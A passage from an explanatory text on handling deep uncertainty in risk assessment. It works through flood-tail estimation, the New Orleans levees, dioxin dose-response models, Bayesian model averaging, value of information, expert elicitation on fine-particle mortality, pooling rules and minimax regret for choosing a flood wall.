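The far end of a fitted curve is its least reliable part. On the curve for fish, 1 resident in 1,000 eats more than about 300 grams a day, but a survey of a few hundred people will probably not include anyone who eats that much. Extreme-value analysis is meant to estimate this part of the curve better by concentrating on the largest observations. For floods, a statistician might keep only the highest water level of each year and fit a distribution designed for maxima. One of its parameters controls how slowly the probability falls as the water rises. If the probability falls slowly, the distribution has a fat tail.

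The estimated frequency of extreme events depends heavily on the shape of the tail. Suppose the water at some town exceeds 2 metres once in 10 years and 4 metres once in 100 years. If every additional 2 metres makes a flood ten times rarer, an 8-metre flood comes once in 10,000 years. If every doubling of the height makes a flood ten times rarer (a fat tail), an 8-metre flood comes once in 1,000 years. Both curves fit the floods the town is likely to have seen.

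Records of rare events also leave wide margins of error. If a century of records contains one storm of a certain strength, the standard 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about once in 18 years to once in 4,000 years.

The Institute of Medicine committee's example was New Orleans, where the US Army Corps of Engineers built the levees and floodwalls. The committee reported that in the 1970s and 1980s the Corps expected a Category 4 hurricane, the second-strongest class, about once in 100 years. *New Orleans' flood protection system* (2014), an article by the local news organisation The Lens, gives a figure of once in 200 years for the storm the Corps used in its designs. The two estimates may not describe the same event, because The Lens reports that the 200-year figure was for the Louisiana coast and that the Corps first rated the storm Category 3.

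The committee doubted the 100-year estimate because two powerful hurricanes had struck nearby in the preceding 20 years, Betsy in 1965 and Camille in 1969. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, by the committee's own account, Betsy had weakened to Category 3 when it came ashore, and Camille hit Mississippi. Even a Category 4 strike on the city would not have refuted the estimate, since a storm with a 1 percent chance each year has an 18 percent chance of occurring at least once in 20 years.

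More seriously, the city's defences were changing. The Lens reports that in 1985 the National Geodetic Survey told the Corps that a new way of measuring elevation showed its old figures were up to two feet too high. The ground had also been sinking, so walls that should have stood 14 feet above sea level might have stood at only 12. The engineer in charge told staff to keep using the old measurements because the Corps had used them when Congress authorised the project in 1965. The Corps went on reporting that the system would withstand its design storm.

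In the imaginary town, a 4-metre wall that lost two feet (about 0.6 metres) of height would let water over once in 50 or 60 years instead of once in 100, whichever tail is right. A perfect record of past storms would not have revealed this, because the storms had not changed. Process Instrumentation's *IPET Report on Flood Control During Katrina*, a trade-press summary of the official engineering review, says that Hurricane Katrina in 2005 would have flooded much of the city anyway, but that a complete system at the authorised heights would have reduced the losses.

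Extreme-value methods cannot correct this kind of error, because they assume that the process behind the data is stable. The Institute of Medicine committee thought it might be impossible in practice to tell whether a bad prediction came from a badly fitted tail or from a change in the system. In New Orleans it was possible to tell, at least in part, because surveyors had measured the change 20 years before Katrina. The uncertainty about wall heights was therefore not deep, and the Corps could have reduced it by using the new measurements. It now expects to raise the levees as needed over more than 50 years, in some places more than once, as the ground sinks and the sea rises, according to The Waterways Journal's *Corps Releases General Re-evaluation Reports For NOLA-Area Levee Lifts*.

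### Simulations in two dimensions

Most risk estimates combine several uncertain quantities. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each quantity, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times to build a distribution. If the simulation treats differences between people and ignorance about the chemical in the same way, the final distribution mixes the two.

An invented example shows what gets lost. Let the risk to a person, in cancers per 10,000 people exposed, be

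R = m × s × v.

Here *v* is personal sensitivity, which is 0.5 for half the population and 1.5 for the other half. The slope *s*, how steeply risk rises with dose, is either 1 or 3, and nobody knows which. The last factor, *m*, depends on which model is correct. It is 1 if risk rises in a straight line from zero dose, and 0 if the chemical is harmless below some threshold and people's exposure is below that threshold. Each value is equally likely, and the three quantities are independent.

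An ordinary simulation would give a risk of 0 half the time, 0.5 one time in eight, 1.5 one time in four and 4.5 one time in eight. Either half the population faces the risk of 4.5 or nobody does, but a reader might wrongly conclude from these results that one person in eight faces it.

Two-dimensional Monte Carlo simulation avoids this confusion by using two loops. In the outer loop, the computer draws a model and a slope. In the inner loop, it holds them fixed and draws the sensitivities of many people, which produces one population. It then repeats the outer loop. The example is small enough to list every result.

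| Model | Slope | Probability | Risk to less sensitive half | Risk to more sensitive half | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 or 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 1 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Linear | 3 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

Each row describes a possible population, and the probabilities express doubt about which one is real. An official can see that if there is any risk, the more sensitive people always face three times as much as the others. This isn't visible in the ordinary simulation, because a risk of 1.5 could belong to a sensitive person with the low slope or a less sensitive person with the high one.

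A simulation covers only the uncertainties its builders include. In its simulation for the 2005 Clean Air Interstate Rule, the EPA included sampling error in the studies of health effects and of how people value better health, but treated the estimates of emissions and of how pollution travels as exact. The National Academies committee pointed out that the agency's 95 percent intervals therefore did not reflect 95 percent confidence.

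### How much comes from each kind

The same example shows how analysts can divide uncertainty among its sources. The mean risk is ½ × 2 × 1 = 1. The mean of R² is ½ × 5 × 1.25 = 3.125, where 5 is the mean of *s*² and 1.25 is the mean of *v*². The variance, the usual measure of spread, is therefore 3.125 − 1² = 2.125, and it has three parts.

- **Variability.** Under the linear model, the variance between people is 0.25 if the slope is 1 and 2.25 if it is 3, for an average of 1.25. Under the threshold model it is zero. The average over both models is 0.625.
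- **Parameter uncertainty.** Under the linear model, the population's average risk is 1 or 3 depending on the slope, which gives a variance of 1. Under the threshold model the slope makes no difference. The average is 0.5.
- **Model uncertainty.** The average risk is 2 under the linear model and 0 under the threshold model, which gives a variance of 1.

The size of each part depends on the order of calculation. An analyst who averaged over models and slopes before comparing people would attribute only 0.25 to variability. The order used here suits an official who wants to know how unequal people's risks would be if scientists had settled the other questions.

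Nearly half the variance comes from the choice of model, but that result depends on assuming that the two models are equally likely. Suppose instead that the linear model has probability *w*.

| | Equal weights | Linear model has weight *w* |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 1 | 2*w* |
| Variability | 0.625 | 1.25*w* |
| Parameter uncertainty | 0.5 | *w* |
| Model uncertainty | 1 | 4*w*(1 − *w*) |

If the parties cannot agree on *w*, the mean could be anything from 0 to 2 and the model part anything from 0 to 1. Even if they agreed on the size of the model part, they could still disagree about the mean risk. The model part is 0.36 whether *w* is 0.1 or 0.9, but the mean risk is 0.2 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Analysts can still report what follows from each model separately.

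### Two curves for dioxin

TCDD, the most toxic of the dioxins, is a real case with the same structure. Steenland, Deddens and Piacitelli (2001), in *Risk Assessment for 2,3,7,8-Tetrachlorodibenzo-p-Dioxin*, examined 3,538 men who had worked at eight US chemical plants, 256 of whom had died of cancer. They had usable blood measurements for only 170, all from one plant. They used these measurements and job histories to estimate each man's exposure over time, then looked for a curve linking exposure to cancer deaths.

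A power model, in which risk climbs steeply at the lowest doses and then flattens, fitted the data best. A piecewise linear model, made of two straight segments, fitted nearly as well. The researchers used each model to estimate the risk to a man who takes in twice the background amount of TCDD throughout his life. Without the extra intake, about 124 men in 1,000 die of cancer by age 75. The power model predicted 9 additional deaths per 1,000, and the piecewise linear model predicted 0.5.

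The 95 percent intervals around these estimates, 3.2 to 15.7 and 0.2 to 0.8, do not overlap. Each covers only the parameter uncertainty within its own model, so someone who saw only one would badly underestimate how much is unknown.

The EPA used the study in its own assessment of dioxin. It calculated how much TCDD in the body, averaged over a lifetime, would add 1 percent to the risk of cancer. The answer was 1.38 nanograms per kilogram of body weight under the power model and 18.6 under the piecewise linear one. In Appendix A of the 2013 report, the Institute of Medicine committee wrote that choosing the linear model could make a standard more than ten times stricter. That is backwards. The National Research Council's *Health Risks from Dioxin and Related Compounds* (2006), the source of the committee's figures, explains that the EPA divides 0.01 by this dose to get the added risk per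 unit of dioxin:

- power model: 0.01 / 1.38 ≈ 0.0072;
- piecewise linear model: 0.01 / 18.6 ≈ 0.00054.

Under the power model, each nanogram is about 13 times as dangerous, so that model implies the stricter standard. The slip is understandable, because most of the argument about dioxin is between a linear model and a threshold model, and the linear model is the stricter of those two.

The EPA dropped the power model, saying it predicted unreasonably high risks from the dioxin already in ordinary people's bodies. Steenland and colleagues had a similar doubt about its steep slope at low doses. But the National Research Council's dioxin committee complained that the EPA had given no standard for what was reasonable. It asked the agency either to explain the exclusion further or to consider the power model as valid as the others.

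The dioxin committee preferred a curve with a threshold. Dioxin acts by binding to a receptor in cells and does not seem to damage DNA directly. Chemicals that work this way usually have disproportionately small effects at low doses. Neither of the EPA's two curves has a threshold, and when Steenland and colleagues tried adding one, the fit did not improve. The EPA's *Dose-Response Characterization*, a chapter of its 2003 draft, argued that the evidence was not firm enough to replace the linear method.

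More data of the same kind would not have settled this. The EPA extrapolates from the bottom of the range the data cover, so, as the National Research Council committee noted, there will never be direct evidence of a bend below that point. The committee did not accept this lack of evidence as a reason to draw a straight line, and wanted the EPA to give more weight to knowledge of how dioxin acts in the body.

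### Changing one assumption at a time

The National Academies committee described three ways to deal with competing models. Analysts can give each model a probability, compare results under a few plausible models without probabilities, or adopt a default model and leave the uncertainty unquantified. The second is a form of sensitivity analysis, which means changing an assumption and seeing how much the result changes. Analysts often change one input at a time and show the effects in a tornado diagram, a chart of horizontal bars with the longest at the top.

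Sensitivity analysis takes little effort and can show that an uncertainty does not matter to a decision. In the Institute of Medicine committee's pollution example, an agency that would choose the same rule whether deaths rose by 0.5 or 1.5 percent does not need to analyse that number further, provided it trusts the range.

But the length of a bar depends on the starting point. In the invented cancer example, the linear model with a slope of 2 and a sensitivity of 1 gives a risk of 2. From there, changing either the slope or the sensitivity moves the risk between 1 and 3, and switching to the threshold model lowers it to 0, so all three bars have the same length. If the starting point is the threshold model instead, the bars for slope and sensitivity disappear, because the risk stays at 0 when either one changes. Changing one input at a time also misses combinations. A sensitive person has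 a risk of 4.5 if the slope is 3, but no bar in either diagram reaches that high.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of the New Orleans Flood Protection System* (Hallegatte, 2006) found that a standard analysis ruled out protecting the city against a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind. Different assumptions, for example about climate change, could reverse that recommendation. A sensitivity analysis can reveal such a reversal without agreement on probabilities, but it cannot show which recommendation to follow.

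### Averaging the models

Bayesian model averaging is a way of giving the models probabilities. An analyst gives each model a starting weight, multiplies it by the probability of the observed data under that model, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The final estimate is the weighted average of the models' predictions. For two models, the new weight of the linear one is

w′ = wL₁ / (wL₁ + (1 − w)L₀),

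where L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of the data under the linear and threshold models.

Suppose the data are twice as probable under the linear model. Someone who gave that model a starting weight of 1/2 would now give it 2/3, and someone who started at 1/10 would now give it 2/11. In the invented example, their estimates of the mean risk are 1.33 and 0.36. Enough data would make their estimates converge if the models made different predictions. When two models explain the data about equally well, as the dioxin curves do, the final weights stay close to the starting ones. The starting weights have to come from something other than these data, often from experts, as they did for five models of groundwater flow around Death Valley.

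Averaging has an advantage over picking the best-fitting model because it keeps the other models' predictions in the estimate. With equal weights, the two dioxin curves give an average of about 5 extra deaths per 1,000. If the weights are right, that is the expected number of deaths, even though it is about ten times one model's prediction and half the other's.

The method assumes, however, that one of the candidate models is true. If none is, more data will usually shift nearly all the weight to whichever candidate is closest to the truth over the range of doses studied. As *w* approaches 1, the model part of the variance, 4*w*(1 − *w*), approaches zero, and the analyst reports almost no model uncertainty while relying on a false model. That model may also be the worst of the candidates at low doses, where the agency needs an estimate but has no data. If dioxin has a threshold, as the National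 Research Council's committee thought likely, no weighting of the EPA's two curves can give the correct risk below it, because both curves give a risk above zero.

Near-duplicate models cause a related problem. If an analyst adds a second linear model, almost identical to the first, and gives all three models equal weight, the probability of a straight line rises from 1/2 to 2/3 even though the analyst has learned nothing.

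Models can also share an error. The EPA relied mainly on three studies of workers exposed to dioxin, all of which estimated past exposure from later blood measurements. Those estimates depend on how quickly the body gets rid of dioxin, and the EPA usually assumed a half-life of 7.1 years. The National Research Council's committee noted that if the true half-life was 4 years, the workers' past exposure was roughly four times as high as estimated, so dioxin would be correspondingly less dangerous. The size of the correction would differ between the studies, but all of them would be wrong in the same direction, so averaging them would not remove the error.

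A formula shows the limit. If *n* estimates each have an error variance of σ² and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging three equally precise studies with independent errors reduces the variance to a third of a single study's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to two-thirds, and no number of studies can reduce it below half. Shared errors can also affect multi-step models of AI catastrophe, because several steps may rely on the same assumption.

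### What it is worth to find out

An agency that is unsure about a model can act now or pay for research first. In an example of the value of information from the Institute of Medicine committee's 2013 report, a firm chooses between a safe $500,000 and a 40 percent chance of $1 million, and knowing the outcome in advance is worth $200,000. The committee showed that expected regret gives the same answer. Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in that future. A firm that takes the safe option has no regret if the gamble would have failed and $500,000 of regret if it would have succeeded, so its expected regret is 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000.

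Real research can be wrong. Suppose the firm can buy a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the event is going to happen. The forecast will be favourable with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and after a favourable forecast the chance of the event is 0.32/0.44, or about 73 percent. The firm should gamble if the forecast is favourable and take the safe option otherwise. Its expected profit rises to $600,000, so the forecast is worth $100,000. A forecast that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable one raises the chance of the event only to 50 percent, which makes the gamble no better than the safe option.

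These calculations require a list of options, the payoff from each, the probability of the event and the accuracy of the forecast. Under deep uncertainty, any of these may be missing or disputed. The committee added that an agency has to count the losses from delay and justify to the public its decision to wait, although many of the assumptions behind the calculation are subjective and hard to defend.

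If the firm knows the payoffs but not the chance of the event, *p*, it can still calculate the most that perfect information could be worth. The value is $500,000 × *p* when *p* is below one half and $500,000 × (1 − *p*) when it is above, so it can never exceed $250,000. The firm should refuse any study that costs more than that, but it cannot tell whether a $50,000 study is worth buying.

The invented cancer example has a similar gap. Suppose a rule that would remove the risk is worth its cost only if the average risk is above 0.4 per 10,000. If the models have equal weights, the average is 1 and the agency should adopt the rule. A study of the slope would change the average to 0.5 or 1.5, both above 0.4, so the study has no value for this decision. If the linear model has a weight of 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the agency should still adopt the rule, but learning that the slope is 1 would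 lower the average to 0.3 and reverse the decision, so the study has value. People who disagree about the weight may therefore disagree about which research to fund.

A study that settled which model is right would have some value at any weight between 0 and 1 on the linear model, because the rule is worth adopting only if that model is right. Such a study may be impractical. For dioxin, it might have to distinguish between no extra deaths, as under a threshold, and the 0.5 extra deaths per 1,000 that the piecewise linear model predicts. By the usual statistical standards, that would require following nearly 7 million people at each of two exposure levels until age 75.

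## Formal elicitation of expert judgment

When the study that would settle a question is impractical, an agency can ask specialists what they think it would find. Expert elicitation is a formal way to do this, in which interviewers define a quantity precisely and obtain each specialist's answer as a set of probabilities. The Institute of Medicine committee recommended the method for model and parameter uncertainty, and quoted an EPA definition that limits it to scientific questions, "to the exclusion of personal or social values and preferences".

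### Steps of an elicitation

The choice of experts can determine the result, so analysts often let other specialists nominate them. The analysts then write questions about things that somebody could in principle measure. For example, they might ask for the percentage change in annual deaths after a stated fall in pollution, rather than how dangerous air pollution is. Designing the questions usually takes many months, according to Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues in *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty*, a 2009 guide for US climate researchers. They found that in past elicitations, differences in how experts understood a question sometimes mattered as much as the technique for obtaining the probabilities.

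Experts tend to be overconfident. When they give ranges they are 90 percent sure of, the truth usually falls inside less than 90 percent of the time. Some interviewers try to train experts out of this with a quiz on encyclopedia facts. Morgan and colleagues say the research shows little or no benefit from such training, and that challenging each answer works better. For example, an interviewer might ask an expert who gives 10 as the highest plausible value to explain how the truth could be 12. An expert who can think of a way should consider raising the limit.

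Interviewers also ask for the highest and lowest plausible values before the best guess, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. They usually question experts one at a time, because groups that argue face to face often converge on the opinion of a dominant member and become more confident without becoming more accurate. Morgan and colleagues suggest that experts discuss the evidence together and then answer alone. The analysts either combine the answers or report them separately.

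### Fine particles and mortality

The EPA's largest benefit estimates depend on how many deaths fine particles cause. These particles are known as PM2.5 because they are less than 2.5 micrometres across. Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the dollar benefits in the agency's main analyses of the Clean Air Act. Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006) describes an elicitation that the EPA commissioned to find out how uncertain the number of deaths from PM2.5 was.

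The consulting firm asked 32 of the field's most published authors for nominations, and 25 sent lists. Nine experts joined the panel through these nominations, but most were epidemiologists, so the firm recruited three more from a list supplied by the Health Effects Institute, a research organisation. The final panel had eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one medical specialist.

Each expert estimated the percentage by which annual deaths among US adults would fall if the average concentration of fine particles fell permanently by one microgram per cubic metre. They were to assume that every type of particle fell in proportion. Most interviews took an eight-hour day, about half of it spent on the evidence. The experts wrote possible sources of error on cards and ranked them, then gave their estimates. Software converted the percentages into numbers of deaths, so that an expert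 could compare the result with other figures, such as deaths from smoking. The interviewers planned to ask for the extremes first, but some experts found that unnatural and began with the median.

| Expert | Probability that particles cause deaths | Median fall in deaths (%) | 90 percent range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Range assumes that particles cause deaths* | | | |
| E | 99% | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
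| L | 99% | 1.0 | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| B | 98% | 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.6 |
| D | 95% | 0.9 | 0.35 to 1.4 |
| I | 95% | 1.3 | 0.38 to 2.1 |
| G | 70% | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| K | 35% | 0.7 | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| *Range includes doubt about cause* | | | |
| F | 100% | 1.1 | 0.77 to 1.6 |
| C | 99% | 1.2 | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| J | 99% | 0.9 | 0.15 to 2.0 |
| A | 95% | 1.6 | 0.29 to 2.9 |
| H | 90% | 0.7 | 0 to 2.0 |

Experts B, F, K and L gave separate answers for cleaner and more polluted air, and the table shows their answers for more polluted air. The study's summary gives the highest median as 1.6, apparently missing expert E's higher one.

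Nearly all the experts' ranges were wider than the margins of error in the main epidemiological studies. Industrial Economics took this as a sign that the interviews had captured more of the uncertainty. That is plausible, because a study's margin of error mostly reflects sampling error, but a wide range can still miss the true value. In a pilot two years earlier, five experts had given medians between 0 and 0.7 percent. The firm attributed the rise since then mainly to new research, though the panel had also changed.

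The EPA used the pilot's results in its uncertainty analysis for the Clean Air Interstate Rule and commissioned the larger study for later rules. The EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) cites the larger study as evidence on whether fine particles have a safe level. Eleven of the twelve experts had seen too little evidence to assume a safe level for the whole population, and expert K put the chance of one at 50 percent.

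The agency has since stopped putting a dollar value on these benefits. Harvard EELP's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to 12 January 2026, when the EPA issued a rule on combustion turbines. According to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), the agency said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", and a spokesperson said it would still consider the health effects. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* objects that the analyses will now quantify only what companies pay to comply.

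Reporting the experts' ranges would have answered the complaint about precision better than omitting the benefit, which counts it as zero in the dollar total. Even expert K's answers in 2006 implied an effect above zero. Multiplying K's 35 percent by the median of 0.7 percent gives an average effect of about 0.25 percent, though this is rough because it treats the two judgments as independent.

### Scoring experts on known answers

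Roger Cooke's method, the Classical Model, tests experts' accuracy, which Industrial Economics did not do. Each expert answers extra questions, often ten or more, from their own field, whose answers the analysts already know or soon will. For each question the expert gives a low value, a median and a high value, meant as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If these are accurate, about 5 percent of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45 percent between the low value and the median, 45 percent between the median and the high value, and 5 percent above the high value.

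The expert's calibration score measures how well the results fit that pattern. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines it as a p-value, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose that on ten questions, one true value falls below the expert's range, one falls above it, and eight fall within it, four on each side of the median. The score is about 0.83. If two fall below the range, three fall above it, and five fall within it, two on one side of the median and three on the other, the score is about 0.014.

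An information score rewards narrow ranges, since anyone could be well calibrated by giving very wide ones. The method weights experts by the product of their calibration and information scores and can exclude poorly calibrated ones. If the two experts in the example were equally informative, the first would get about 60 times the weight of the second.

Such differences are common. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reviewed 33 applications of the method and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. The largest validation, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. It calculated weights from about 80 percent of each study's questions and tested them on the rest, repeating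 this for different splits. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two were equally good, the chance of a result that lopsided would be less than one in five million.

The advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the held-out questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. To check whether the best experts had just been lucky, Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels did not reproduce the differences in skill between the real experts.

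In the same data, accuracy also depends on whether analysts average the experts' medians or their whole distributions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging medians with equal weights typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from Cooke's best method. Cooke's method therefore reduced error by about 39 percent, although Cooke and colleagues call it a 65 percent reduction.

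The main weakness is that the target question usually has no known answer. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* acknowledges that true out-of-sample tests are rarely possible. The evidence therefore shows that people who do well on some checkable questions do well on others like them, but not that they are better at judging something nobody has observed. Industrial Economics considered scoring its panel but doubted that it could find questions equally fair to epidemiologists and toxicologists.

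Morgan and colleagues report that some decision scientists are unconvinced by the weights, and that in earlier comparisons simple combinations usually did about as well as sophisticated ones. The 2020 results are fairly strong evidence against that last point, although Cooke helped produce them. The method also takes a lot of work, and Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

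### Pooling five probabilities

Suppose five experts put the probability of some disaster at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 70 percent, and nobody can score them. Pooling means combining their answers by a stated rule, such as the mean or the median. A less familiar rule is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back:

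(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 2.33)^(1/5) ≈ 0.050, and 0.050/1.050 ≈ 4.8 percent.

| Rule | Result | If 70% becomes 90% | If 0.1% becomes 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.2% | 23.2% | 19.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.8% | 6.1% | 1.9% |

The mean is right if exactly one expert has the correct account of the world and each is equally likely to be that person. The most worried expert contributes 14 of the mean's 19.2 percentage points. The median uses only the order of the answers, which makes sense if extreme answers are probably mistakes. The geometric mean suits experts who are estimating the same thing with errors that tend to cancel out on the odds scale. It is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

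The rules also differ when experts update on new evidence. Suppose all five experts accept a finding that doubles the odds of disaster. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.1 percent whether the analyst pools before or after the experts update. The mean gives 25.5 percent if the experts update first and 32.2 percent if the analyst pools first. But if two disasters cannot both happen, the experts' mean probabilities for each add up to their mean probability that either happens, which the geometric mean of odds does not guarantee.

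None of the three rules adjusts for experts having independent evidence. Suppose two people start at 50 percent and each reaches 70 percent from independent evidence. Someone who had seen both sets of evidence would reach about 84 percent, but all three rules give 70. The rules are therefore better suited to experts who have mostly read the same research.

The choice of rule can determine what an agency does. Suppose a protective measure has a break-even probability of 10 percent, meaning that it is worth its cost only when the probability of disaster is higher than that. An agency that uses the mean would then adopt the measure, while one that uses either of the other two rules would not. Surveys about AI catastrophe raise the same problem when their means and medians differ widely.

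The disaster will either happen or not, and each of the five experts has already expressed uncertainty about that in a single number. It would therefore be a mistake to read their answers as showing that the probability lies between 0.1 and 70 percent, with 5 percent the most likely value. Morgan and colleagues attribute this mistake to the idea, which Cooke also rejects, that there is a "true" probability to measure. The spread also depends on which experts the analyst invites. If the analyst adds ten colleagues of the least worried expert, the answers will bunch near zero although nothing about the disaster has changed.

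The same applies to a measurable quantity such as the effect of fine particles. The medians in the table run from 0.7 to 2.0 percent, but expert H's range alone runs from 0 to 2.0. Industrial Economics chose its panel to cover the range of respected opinion, so the number of experts holding a view is weak evidence of how common that view is in the field. Most of the experts also relied on the same two long-term studies, whose lead authors were both on the panel. If those studies share an error, all twelve experts could be wrong in the same direction. For these reasons the firm refused to publish a pooled estimate.

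### Numbers or models

Experts who give different answers may share a model and disagree about a number in it, or they may have different models. Experts who give the same answer may also have different models. One might say 20 percent because they are confident in a model that gives 20 percent. Another might say 20 percent because they think there is a one-in-four chance that a mechanism exists, and an 80 percent chance of disaster only if it does. Research that settled whether the mechanism exists would move the second expert to 0 or 80 percent and might not affect the first.

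Interviewers can tell these people apart by asking first how likely each model is, and then what they would estimate if that model were correct. The fine-particle study did this with seven experts. Experts D and E were both almost sure that particles cause deaths and drew curves of the same shape with no threshold, but their medians were 0.9 and 2.0, so they disagreed about a parameter. Part of the difference may be because E adjusted for a shortage of less-educated people in one of the main studies and D did not.

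G's median was close to D's, but G gave only a 70 percent chance that particles cause deaths. Their disagreement is mainly about the model. Proof of causation would change G's estimate much more than D's.

Even this method can mislead if experts understand the question differently. D thought it very likely that particles contribute to deaths, but very unlikely that they cause all the deaths researchers attribute to them. K seems to have had the second claim partly in mind, so some of K's doubt may come from the wording.

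Asking experts about a related quantity can also reveal a model disagreement. In 1995 Morgan and David Keith published an elicitation of 16 climate scientists. All but one gave broadly similar answers when asked how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. They disagreed much more about how the temperature difference between the equator and the poles would change, including whether it would grow or shrink. Estimates of warming from doubled carbon dioxide were already well known, so agreement on them was weak evidence that the scientists understood the climate in the same way.

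Interviewers can also ask experts how future evidence would change their answers. If the same finding would raise one expert's probability and lower another's, the two probably have different models. Morgan and colleagues warn that most people find such questions difficult.

### When the parties reject each other's models

The Institute of Medicine committee thought, without citing evidence, that elicitation was unlikely to be productive when the main parties to a decision disagree about the model, the starting probabilities or the costs. Morgan and Max Henrion, who wrote a textbook on uncertainty in 1990, saw such disagreement as a reason to elicit. Industrial Economics cites their view that experts' separate answers can reveal divisions between disciplines or between reasonable choices of theory. Both also worked on the 2009 climate guide from which the committee took its time-based account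 of deep uncertainty.

The committee is right if "productive" means that an elicitation ends the dispute. A company that rejects the scientists' model has no reason to accept their numbers. Twenty years after the fine-particle study, the EPA itself stopped using dollar estimates of the benefits. An elicitation also can't settle how much a life or a job is worth, because the EPA's definition of elicitation excludes values.

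Elicitation can still show what the experts disagree about and whether it matters. Despite the dispute over causation, Industrial Economics found in a trial calculation that no single expert changed a pooled estimate of the benefits by more than 8 percent. Elicitation can also uncover doubts missing from a consensus. In 2006 Morgan and others asked 24 specialists how strongly airborne particles affect the Earth's heat balance. Thirteen of them gave more than a 1-in-20 chance to values below the range that the UN's climate panel published at about the same time.

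The committee's claim is therefore too broad. Experts who disagree about models and starting probabilities can still be asked for their estimates, though their disagreement is a reason not to pool the answers. When schools of thought barely overlap, Morgan and colleagues advise analysing the decision separately for each. The five experts in the example would disagree about a measure with a break-even probability of 10 percent, but all would support one with a break-even probability of 0.05 percent.

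## Scenario and robustness studies

People who disagree about a probability can still agree on what to do. The five experts, for example, would agree on a measure with a low enough break-even probability. Analysts use scenario and robustness studies, the Institute of Medicine committee's tools for deep uncertainty, to look for options that people can support despite such disagreement. They describe many possible futures and identify where each option fails, instead of estimating which future is most likely.

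### Starting from the plan

Planners can still make ordinary risk calculations within each scenario, because the scenario fixes the disputed facts by assumption. The Institute of Medicine committee added that if people disagree about values, planners can write scenarios that include the disputed values too.

*Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (Lempert, 2014) contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. Usually, the parties first agree on assumptions about the future, and an analyst then ranks the options. Alternatively, they can start with a proposed plan, test it under many sets of assumptions, and look for a decision they can all accept, though for different reasons. Lempert argues that the usual order encourages opponents of a plan to attack the forecast, which may be harder to defend than the plan. The decades of argument over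 dioxin are at least consistent with this.

Lempert wants to keep both models and cost–benefit analysis. Some economists had called the models behind climate policy too inaccurate to be useful for weighing costs and benefits, but he thought this was an overreaction. A model that cannot predict the future can still show what would follow from a given set of assumptions.

### Three flood walls

Suppose a coastal town must choose between a low wall, a high wall, and a wall it can extend later. The table gives each wall's total cost in three futures, in millions, including construction and flood damage. The regret, in brackets, is the cost minus the lowest cost in that column.

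| Option | Mild | Medium | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 2 (0) | 8 (1) | 20 (10) | 10 |
| High wall | 9 (7) | 9 (2) | 10 (0) | 7 |
| Extendable wall | 4 (2) | 7 (0) | 13 (3) | 3 |

The minimax regret rule selects the extendable wall, because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other option. Savage proposed this rule in 1951, three years before he published his argument that a reasonable person acts on definite probabilities. A town that cared only about its highest possible cost would build the high wall, which never costs more than 10.

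If the town accepts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three futures, the low wall has the lowest expected cost:

- low wall: 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 5.0;
- extendable wall: 0.7 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.1 × 13 = 5.5;
- high wall: 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.1.

Now suppose people agree that the medium future has probability 0.2 but disagree about the probability of the severe one, *s*. The mild future then has probability 0.8 − *s*, and the expected costs are

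- low wall: 3.2 + 18*s*;
- extendable wall: 4.6 + 9*s*;
- high wall: 9 + *s*.

The low wall is cheapest when *s*, the probability of the severe future, is below 1.4/9, or about 16 percent. The extendable wall is cheapest between 16 and 55 percent, and the high wall is cheapest above that. Two officials who put the probability at 20 and 50 percent can therefore agree to build the extendable wall. Officials who put it at 5 and 20 percent would still choose different walls, but they only need to settle whether the probability is above 16 percent.

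Designing a better option, the extendable wall, ended the first pair's dispute without any new evidence about the sea. If the town could choose only between the low and high walls, the switch from low to high would come at about 34 percent, and the pair would want different walls.

### A water plan in 200 futures

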